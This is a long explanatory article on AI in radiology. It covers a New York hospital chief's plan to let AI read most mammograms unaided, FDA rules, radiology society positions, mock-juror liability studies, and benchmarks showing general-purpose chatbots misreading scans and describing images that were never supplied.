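Vara's certificate applies in Europe. In the United States, a mammogram usually has only one reader. Mitchell Katz runs the 11 hospitals of NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest public hospital system. He said on 25 March 2026 that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he wants AI to read first and radiologists to check only the scans it finds abnormal, so no radiologist would read most women's mammograms.

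### Radiologists as second readers

Under this plan, a radiologist would read second, and only the scans of women whom the AI had flagged. The Dallas patients wanted that review more than any other check. But no human would read the scans of women whom the AI cleared. Very few of the Dallas women accepted that, even at Parkland, whose patients probably resemble Katz's more closely.

The plan also goes well beyond what Vara's software is certified to do. That software must leave uncertain scans to a radiologist, but Katz reportedly didn't mention an uncertain group. If the AI flagged about one mammogram in ten, as American radiologists do, it would clear the other nine, including many that Vara's software would have passed to a radiologist. PRAIM provides no evidence that it is safe to leave those scans unread by a radiologist.

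Katz argued that AI could produce "major savings" and give more women access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, agreed that it would be a "game-changer" for a safety-net institution.

The savings may be smaller than they sound, even though American radiologists earn more than $350,000 a year on average, according to Fortune (2024). Jack Brunner directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, which Katz used to run. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from the American Roentgen Ray Society's April meeting, he says that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, and that the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing every radiologist with free software would therefore save it less than $92 million a year.

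New York's finances may differ, and Brunner's figures don't refute the argument about access. A hospital that can't recruit enough radiologists might want AI even if it saved no money. But AI would shorten the wait for screening only if the delay came from reading the scans, and it wouldn't provide more mammography machines or radiographers.

Other doctors' main objections concerned safety and professional judgement. Doctors Council (2026), a union with members throughout Katz's hospitals, urged management to "value healers over algorithms" and said technology should strengthen doctors' expertise, not replace it. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". AI would certainly miss some cancers, as radiologists do, but Suhail did not estimate which would miss more.

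Radiologists have also heard such predictions before. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, and that their number in the United States has grown since. Hinton's mistake about timing is weak evidence about what current software can do.

### Wrong three times in 10,000

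David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network and spoke on the same panel as Katz, made the most specific claim about accuracy. He said that a negative result from his hospitals' AI is wrong about three times in 10,000 for women who aren't at high risk. Radiology Business mentions no study behind the figure. Lubarsky also said the AI is "actually better than human beings", though Semafor attributes that phrase to Katz.

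Lubarsky's figure corresponds to a negative predictive value of 99.97%. It is a share of the women whom the AI cleared, so it can't be compared directly with another common statistic, which Fortune attributes to the National Cancer Institute, that routine mammograms miss about 20% of breast cancers. That 20% is a share of the women who had cancer. The imaginary reader in the first section also missed 20% of cancers, yet was wrong about only 12 in 10,000 of the women cleared.

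Three in 10,000 would be impressive if it were a complete count. Suppose the AI flags one woman in ten. If 60 women in every 10,000 have cancer, Lubarsky's figure implies a sensitivity of about 96%. If only 20 in every 10,000 have cancer, because high-risk women are left out, the implied sensitivity is about 87%, similar to that of the American radiologists in Lehman's study.

The count is probably incomplete, because a hospital usually learns that a negative result was wrong only when the cancer is found later. The Australian programme's figure of eight or nine in 10,000 includes cancers diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram. A hospital that stopped counting after six months would get a much lower figure even if its readings were no more accurate.

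A quicker method is to count the cancers that radiologists find on scans the AI has cleared. In PRAIM, this count was 1.7 in 10,000, lower than Lubarsky's figure. But it leaves out every cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so it can't show that AI is better than radiologists. Figures from ordinary practice may also reflect physicians' work as well as the AI's, since a physician must still interpret each mammogram in American hospitals.

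Sample size matters too. Three missed cancers among 10,000 women would be compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000, which overlaps with the Australian rate. Thirty among 100,000 would narrow the range to between 2.0 and 4.3 in 10,000.

To support Lubarsky's claim, researchers would need to have AI and radiologists read the same mammograms separately, then follow all the women for at least a year. They would also need to compare false alarms, because AI can miss fewer cancers simply by flagging more women. ScreenTrustCAD made part of this comparison in Stockholm and found that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. That is better evidence for Katz's plan than the three-in-10,000 figure, although the researchers had not yet counted the interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

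### What US rules would have to change

Katz asked the other hospital leaders why they shouldn't push New York State to let AI read images without a radiologist. Changing state rules wouldn't be enough for mammograms, because the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act, which the FDA enforces, requires a qualified physician to interpret them.

The software would also need FDA authorisation to read images alone. The usual route, 510(k), relies on similarity to an existing product, but software that replaces a physician has a different use from software that assists one. Its maker would probably have to use a more demanding route, either De Novo classification or premarket approval, and show directly that the product was safe and effective. The FDA set a precedent outside radiology in 2018 when, after a trial with 900 patients, it authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye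 disease without a clinician interpreting the images.

On 1 April 2026, a week after the panel, the FDA denied a much more modest request. The software company Harrison.ai had asked the agency to let companies with one cleared detection, diagnosis or triage product sell later ones without a new 510(k) review. The petition did not propose autonomous reading, and one of its conditions was that the main users be able to interpret the images without the software.

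The FDA's reasons are still relevant to Katz's plan. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's review of several years of successful applications in one category of detection or diagnosis software. The FDA had put every one of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had an authorised product of this kind, so a company's earlier success did not reliably predict whether its next application would be sound.

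Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that a physician often can't tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. If radiologists who look at every scan can miss a fault in the software, one would be even harder to notice in a hospital where nobody looked at the scans the AI had cleared.

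The petition drew more than 45 public comments, most of them opposed. The FDA suggested that companies instead use "predetermined change control plans," which let a company and the agency agree in advance on specified future updates.

### The radiology societies since 2020

The main American radiology societies opposed autonomous AI well before Katz spoke. In 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) urged the FDA to hold off on creating an approval route for it. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that their request explicitly covered software that identifies normal examinations. They argued that AI often performed poorly across varied groups of patients, and that no one had a reliable way to check that it stayed accurate over time.

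They wanted the FDA to wait until existing AI was more widely used and had a documented record of safety and effectiveness under supervision. Radiologists have an obvious interest in this question, but these conditions are reasonable. AI is now much more widely available, but the evidence has lagged. Very few of the radiology products on the market are linked to a registered prospective trial.

The societies were open to some autonomous uses and suggested starting with software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as osteoporosis or emphysema, on scans taken for another reason. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the finding gets buried in the report and nobody adds it to the patient's list of medical problems. If the software made a mistake, the patient would usually be no worse off, because a radiologist would still read the scan.

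By 2024, the two societies had joined three others, from Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, in a statement on how to develop, buy and monitor AI. RSNA's president, Curtis Langlotz, called AI tools "an essential part of radiology's future".

The American College of Radiology (ACR) still wants a physician to interpret the scan. In its comment on the Harrison.ai petition, the ACR (2026) said that the software's main users should be able to read images without it, and that AI should add to their judgement rather than replace it. Its members feared that a lighter FDA review would leave hospitals to check the products themselves without payment, and that small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

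The college suggested that if users must already be qualified to read alone, the FDA could consider dropping its requirement that AI improve readers' performance, and judge the software's own accuracy instead. But early computer-aided detection software and the AI in the chest X-ray experiment both performed well on their own without making qualified radiologists more accurate on average, so software meant to be used only with a radiologist needs to be tested with one.

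The American College of Radiology has done more to address the concern about long-term accuracy. At its 2026 annual meeting, it approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for hospitals and clinics to follow. It also runs a registry, Assess-AI, to help them monitor how their software performs.

### What radiologists say about AI

Radiologists can be open to AI as a reader and still have limited trust in it. Jovanović and colleagues, who held the focus groups with Serbian women, also held two with radiologists in July 2024, one with nine specialists and one with seven trainees. All of the radiologists thought AI could only assist people, under human supervision. But one specialist described it as "just another reader in a row", while a trainee spoke of "replacing one reader", so the term "second reader" is ambiguous among radiologists as well as patients.

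The same trainee saw a case for AI as triage, since it is easier to train a model to rule out a scan with nothing on it than to identify an abnormality. Another participant worked in a small town where only one person reads each mammogram, usually at night and often on Sundays, because there are too few radiologists. Serbia's programme is supposed to have two readers. Using AI as the second reader there would not replace anyone, and could give women a check they currently don't get.

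Before trusting AI, the Serbian radiologists wanted scientific validation, approval by an independent body and the chance to test it themselves on "thousands and thousands of mammograms". Even then, they would put their own opinion first. One specialist said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results", but would use AI to check a scan that looked benign.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found a similar attitude in its survey of a larger group of 65 radiologists, who read scans remotely with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain.

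| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| The AI rarely misses important bleeds | 43.1% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |

A second reader is useful mainly when it disagrees, because that is when it can correct a mistake. If these radiologists acted as they said they would, the AI would confirm their correct readings but rarely help them catch something they had missed. They may act differently in practice, though. The Cologne radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and few people would admit in a survey to deferring to software.

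The radiologists' answers about false alarms are impressions, not a measured error rate. Still, frequent false alarms are a plausible complaint about software that looks for an uncommon condition. A third of these radiologists thought checking the false alarms took more time than the AI was worth, a poor result for a technology that hospitals often buy to save time.

Views on how AI would affect skills were more mixed. The Serbian participants expected it to help train younger colleagues, but Wu fears that trainees who always have AI will never learn to notice its mistakes. Katz's plan would add another problem, because radiologists would rarely see a mammogram that the AI had classified as normal.

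Liability worries radiologists in several countries. *Radiologist burnout* describes a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. When the European Society of Radiology asked its members who should answer for harm involving AI, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Jovanović and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which most radiologists would be uncomfortable taking responsibility for AI triage. Their own participants barely mentioned liability, although a couple said that someone would have to account for the software's errors.

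### How mock jurors judged a missed diagnosis

A radiologist who disagrees with AI takes a legal risk if the AI turns out to be right. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how large that risk might be. More than 1,300 members of the public judged imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other he or she had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

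The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In two, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it as the radiologist had. The remaining two repeated these, but also told participants how often the AI made errors. Brown University gives these results for the brain case:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
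| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the bleed, the share siding with the patient was nearly 20 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was about six points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Disagreeing with the AI therefore seems to hurt a radiologist's defence more than agreeing with it helps.

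On these figures, AI would hurt the average radiologist in court if it had found more than about a quarter of the abnormalities that patients sued over. (At 24%, the weighted average of 50% and 75% is 56%, the same as without AI.) Radiologists as a group could still face fewer lawsuits, because AI may prevent some of the misses.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its error rate cut the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. This was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Lubarsky's three in 10,000 is the same kind of figure. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it doesn't. Participants may also have reasoned that if such software rarely overlooks a bleed, this one must have been very hard to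 see.

Disclosure also led people to judge radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The useful figure for these radiologists is the share of the AI's alarms that are false. For the aneurysm software that Kim and colleagues considered, that share would be about nine in ten, and a jury that knew this might well understand why a radiologist dismissed an alarm.

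The experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about anyone's chance of losing a case. Participants read a short summary online, without the expert witnesses or deliberation of a jury trial, and many real claims never reach trial.

The effect may not depend on American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians to judge a hypothetical doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. The doctor had accepted or rejected AI advice to give either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The physicians represented the medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily to decide such cases.

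When a doctor gave a non-standard dose, Americans rated the decision 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose, and 4.74 if the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. German physicians showed a larger gap, about three-quarters of a point, while other Germans showed no clear difference. Choosing a dose isn't the same as reading a scan, but the result suggests that medical experts may also judge a doctor more harshly for overruling AI.

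### The pressure to recall

Fear of a lawsuit could make radiologists follow an AI alarm even when they think it is false. Suppose a radiologist considers only their own legal risk. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has the disease, *J* the chance that a jury would side with the patient after a miss, *D* the cost of losing the case and *c* the cost to the radiologist of an unnecessary recall. The radiologist will recall the patient when

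p > c / (J × D).

If an AI alarm raises *J* from 56% to 75%, this threshold falls by a quarter. A radiologist who recalled patients with at least a 4% chance of disease would now recall them at 3%. Real radiologists care about their patients as well as lawsuits, so the change would probably be smaller. Some increase in recalls is also justified, because an alarm from accurate software means disease is more likely. But the extra recalls due to *J* alone protect the radiologist without giving the patient any better reason for a test.

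Two small experiments show some sign of this. In the Munich experiment, two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an alarm they doubted. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with simulated AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The wrong results led them into errors, but less often when they believed that no one would keep the AI's output on file. In court, such a record can show that the radiologist ignored a correct warning. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images.

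Hospitals could reduce this pressure by changing how radiologists use AI. Bernstein's team tested this in a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which asked 282 people to judge another missed brain bleed. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing that result. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had read it twice. But AJMC (2026) notes that no one knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

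Katz's plan would make the pressure to recall much harder to avoid. Radiologists would see only the scans that the AI had flagged, and their main job would be to filter out its false alarms. Each time they cleared a woman, they would be overruling the AI and taking on the extra legal risk. If they responded by recalling more women, extra tests for healthy patients would use up some of the money that hospitals saved on radiologists.

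## General-purpose AI models and AI-drafted radiology reports

The software in the screening trials does one job. Transpara, for example, turns a mammogram into a risk score and a few marks, so it can get little wrong besides the score and the position of the marks. The general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accept almost any scan together with a question, and answer in prose. Like the screening software, they can miss a cancer, but they can also name the wrong organ or describe in detail an abnormality that isn't in the image.

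The difference comes partly from training. Developers train a screening product on scans with known results, and a regulator authorises it for a specific use. A general-purpose model usually starts as a language model trained on vast amounts of text, and its developers then train it to answer questions about images. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a model can often reach the expected answer from the wording of the question and its general knowledge, so it may learn to ignore the image.

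Some products now combine the two approaches. In September 2026, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that DeepHealth built from a foundation model, a model trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks. According to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026), the product detects and locates abnormalities, so its clearance is not evidence that a chatbot can read an X-ray.

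People ask chatbots to read scans anyway. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) surveyed ten radiologists and trainees for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* and found widespread use of consumer AI for difficult cases. Patients also upload their own scans, and those who rely on the chatbot's answer have no human reader.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta's team, at Ashoka University in India, built a test from 50 difficult cases that radiologists and trainees had contributed. Each case was a single image (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray) with one unambiguous diagnosis. Four specialists, four trainees and five AI models each had to name the diagnosis without clinical history. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

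| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Specialist radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The team tested each model three times in August 2025 through its public website. In a separate test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66.

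Some of GPT-5's mistakes resembled a radiologist's, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, but others were stranger. One patient had a swelling at the lower end of the tube that drains the left kidney. GPT-5 missed it, reported multiple cysts in two normal-looking kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. It also described signs of overinflated lungs on another patient's chest X-ray, then concluded that the X-ray was normal.

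The researchers chose cases that would separate experts from novices, so these scores don't measure error rates in ordinary practice. A single image also leaves out much of a radiologist's work. For each CT or MRI scan, someone had already picked the relevant slice, which a radiologist would normally have to find.

The 2025 scores were out of date within months. In November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its developer interface.

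It is less clear than the title suggests that Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees. In the original paper, the trainees' scores by type of scan were 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%, which is hard to reconcile with their overall score of 45%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro only matched them.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In 2026, the same lab released a second version, with 200 cases, that tests whether a reader knows when to leave a diagnosis to someone else. Readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know." According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

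Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists. It didn't lead the main ranking because a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly, and a fully confident answer gains ten points if right and loses ten if wrong. The first reader is fully confident every time, so it gains 1,200 points, loses 800 and finishes with 400. The second answers "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong, so it loses only 200 points and finishes with 1,000, although it is no better at diagnosis.

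The radiologists' remaining advantage in this test therefore seems to be largely that they are better at recognising when they are unsure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best of the models at this. The open-weight models (which anyone can download) and those built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

This weakness matters whenever AI handles the easy scans and passes on the rest. Vara's software and the system from Bahl's team both depend on identifying uncertain cases correctly, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases those are. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI on brain MRI, cites audits in which models' stated confidence in their wrong answers averaged between 82% and 97%.

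Naming a diagnosis from a well-chosen image is also easier than finding an abnormality in a full scan. *ABRA* (2026) tested models on the software that radiologists use to view scans, and they operated it well. When the benchmark supplied the medical answer, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking findings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When the models had to find the abnormality themselves, those scores fell to 0.03 and 0.02, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25.

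The models did better at assigning BI-RADS grades, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. Even so, a model that can identify a rare disease from a single image may be unable to locate a nodule in a stack of images.

### Diagnoses for missing images

Asadi and colleagues, at Stanford University, wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without the pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format and reported no acute abnormality.

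The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. Diagnoses of disease, including emergencies such as heart attacks, outnumbered normal results and refusals combined.

These prompts made the error more likely because they included a statement that one image was attached. In ordinary chat applications, models detected a missing image more often, until the researchers added a similar line about attachments. But a hospital's software could easily create the same situation if an upload failed and the accompanying text still referred to a scan.

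Smaller models have the same problem with mammograms. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four model families with blank images, unrelated photographs or no image, and included an option to reject every answer. On the BI-RADS task, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time, but MedGemma, a model built for medicine, never did.

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models, with and without the images, on six common benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their original scores on average. The table gives results for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without an image.

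| Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the models were getting a lot from the text. Some of that is legitimate medical knowledge, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely than others. The rest may come from questions that were already in the models' training data, or from patterns in the wording of the answers.

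AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports a similar result from a test for human specialists. OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images. Because the images added just five percentage points, someone who saw only the 72% score would greatly overestimate how well the model reads scans.

In a more extreme test, the Stanford team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model that could see the X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is a poor test of reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, because the researchers trained the small model specifically to exploit the benchmark's patterns.

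The last column of the table probably understates the models' accuracy. Three models guessing at random among five options would between them answer about half of the questions correctly, so this filter removes many sound questions and keeps those that every model got wrong. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the same filtering, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures.

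Some of the models' accuracy does come from the images. Adding images raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MedXpertQA-MM by 17 percentage points and the newer Gemini 3 Pro's by 40. Radiology's Last Exam is much harder to pass by guessing from text. Its first version used the same prompt for every case, with no history or answer options, and the cases remain private. The rise in scores on this exam from 30% to over 50% therefore probably also reflects a real improvement in reading images.

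*Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, soon cited the Stanford study in the argument over Katz's plan for New York. The article said that the fabricated findings came from leading models "used for medical imaging". But the models were general-purpose, and Katz was talking about mammogram screening, for which specialised software exists. Software that only scores mammograms isn't given a question from which it could guess an answer, so this failure is a poor argument against it.

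### Reports that AI drafts

In AI report drafting, the AI analyses the scan and writes the findings and conclusion, then a radiologist corrects the text and signs it. This is a form of decision support in which the AI suggests an entire report instead of a mark or a score. It differs from software that summarises a radiologist's dictated findings, because in that case a radiologist has read the scan first.

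The appeal of AI-drafted reports is speed. If the drafts are good enough, each radiologist could report more scans. In its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Harrison.ai, whose petition the FDA rejected in April, cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists grew by 4.7%.

In June 2026, the Israeli company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a breakthrough device designation to First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and priority when it applies for authorisation, but does not allow the company to sell the product. To grant it, the FDA needs only a reasonable expectation that the device could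 improve care for a serious condition, not proof that it does.

A second product, a generative model for chest X-rays, has the same designation, as a headline listed by Hall records.

Harrison.ai launched a drafting model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, in July 2026 and offers it for research. The model uses earlier scans and the patient's clinical details. According to Axis Imaging News, the company says the model was the only one of the AI models tested that passed the short-case part of a British radiology exam. Passing an exam doesn't show how often the model's drafts would contain serious errors on routine scans.

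Those errors are hard to measure. Some common scores count how many words a draft shares with a radiologist's report, but "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" differ by one word and mean opposite things. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.4 on two such measures but lower on a measure of findings and diagnoses, with 71.0% to GPT-5.4's 78.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 31.9% on that measure, possibly because its answers didn't follow the expected format. Some of the company's test cases come from a public teaching collection, so they may have been in the models' training data.

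None of these scores measures the error rate of the report the radiologist signs, which is what matters most to a patient. Suppose a radiologist working alone makes a significant error in 4% of reports, and 10% of the AI's drafts contain one. If editing introduces no new errors, the radiologist must catch 60% of the drafts' errors to match the 4% rate. If only 5% of the drafts contained a significant error, catching 20% of them would be enough.

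Abnormalities that a draft misses may be difficult to catch, because the draft may simply describe the lungs as clear. A false statement about a visible abnormality at least directs the radiologist to the right area. A written draft could also mislead radiologists more than the marks and scores that the Nottingham readers saw, because it gives reasons.

In a South Korean experiment, ten readers assessed 100 chest scans with language-model advice that came in a more accurate and a less accurate version. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers against "persuasive but incorrect rationales", according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers are too few to establish how strong that protection is, and taking advice on a diagnosis differs from editing a finished report.

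Software can guard against the crudest failure, a draft written without the scan, by checking that the image has arrived. It can also run the model again without the image and compare the two reports, since a report that doesn't change can't have depended on the scan. Asadi and colleagues say that a system using checks like these on heart images eliminated descriptions of missing images without losing accuracy.

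To catch subtler errors, a radiologist has to read the scan before reading the AI draft, but a hospital under pressure to clear a backlog has an incentive to skip that step.
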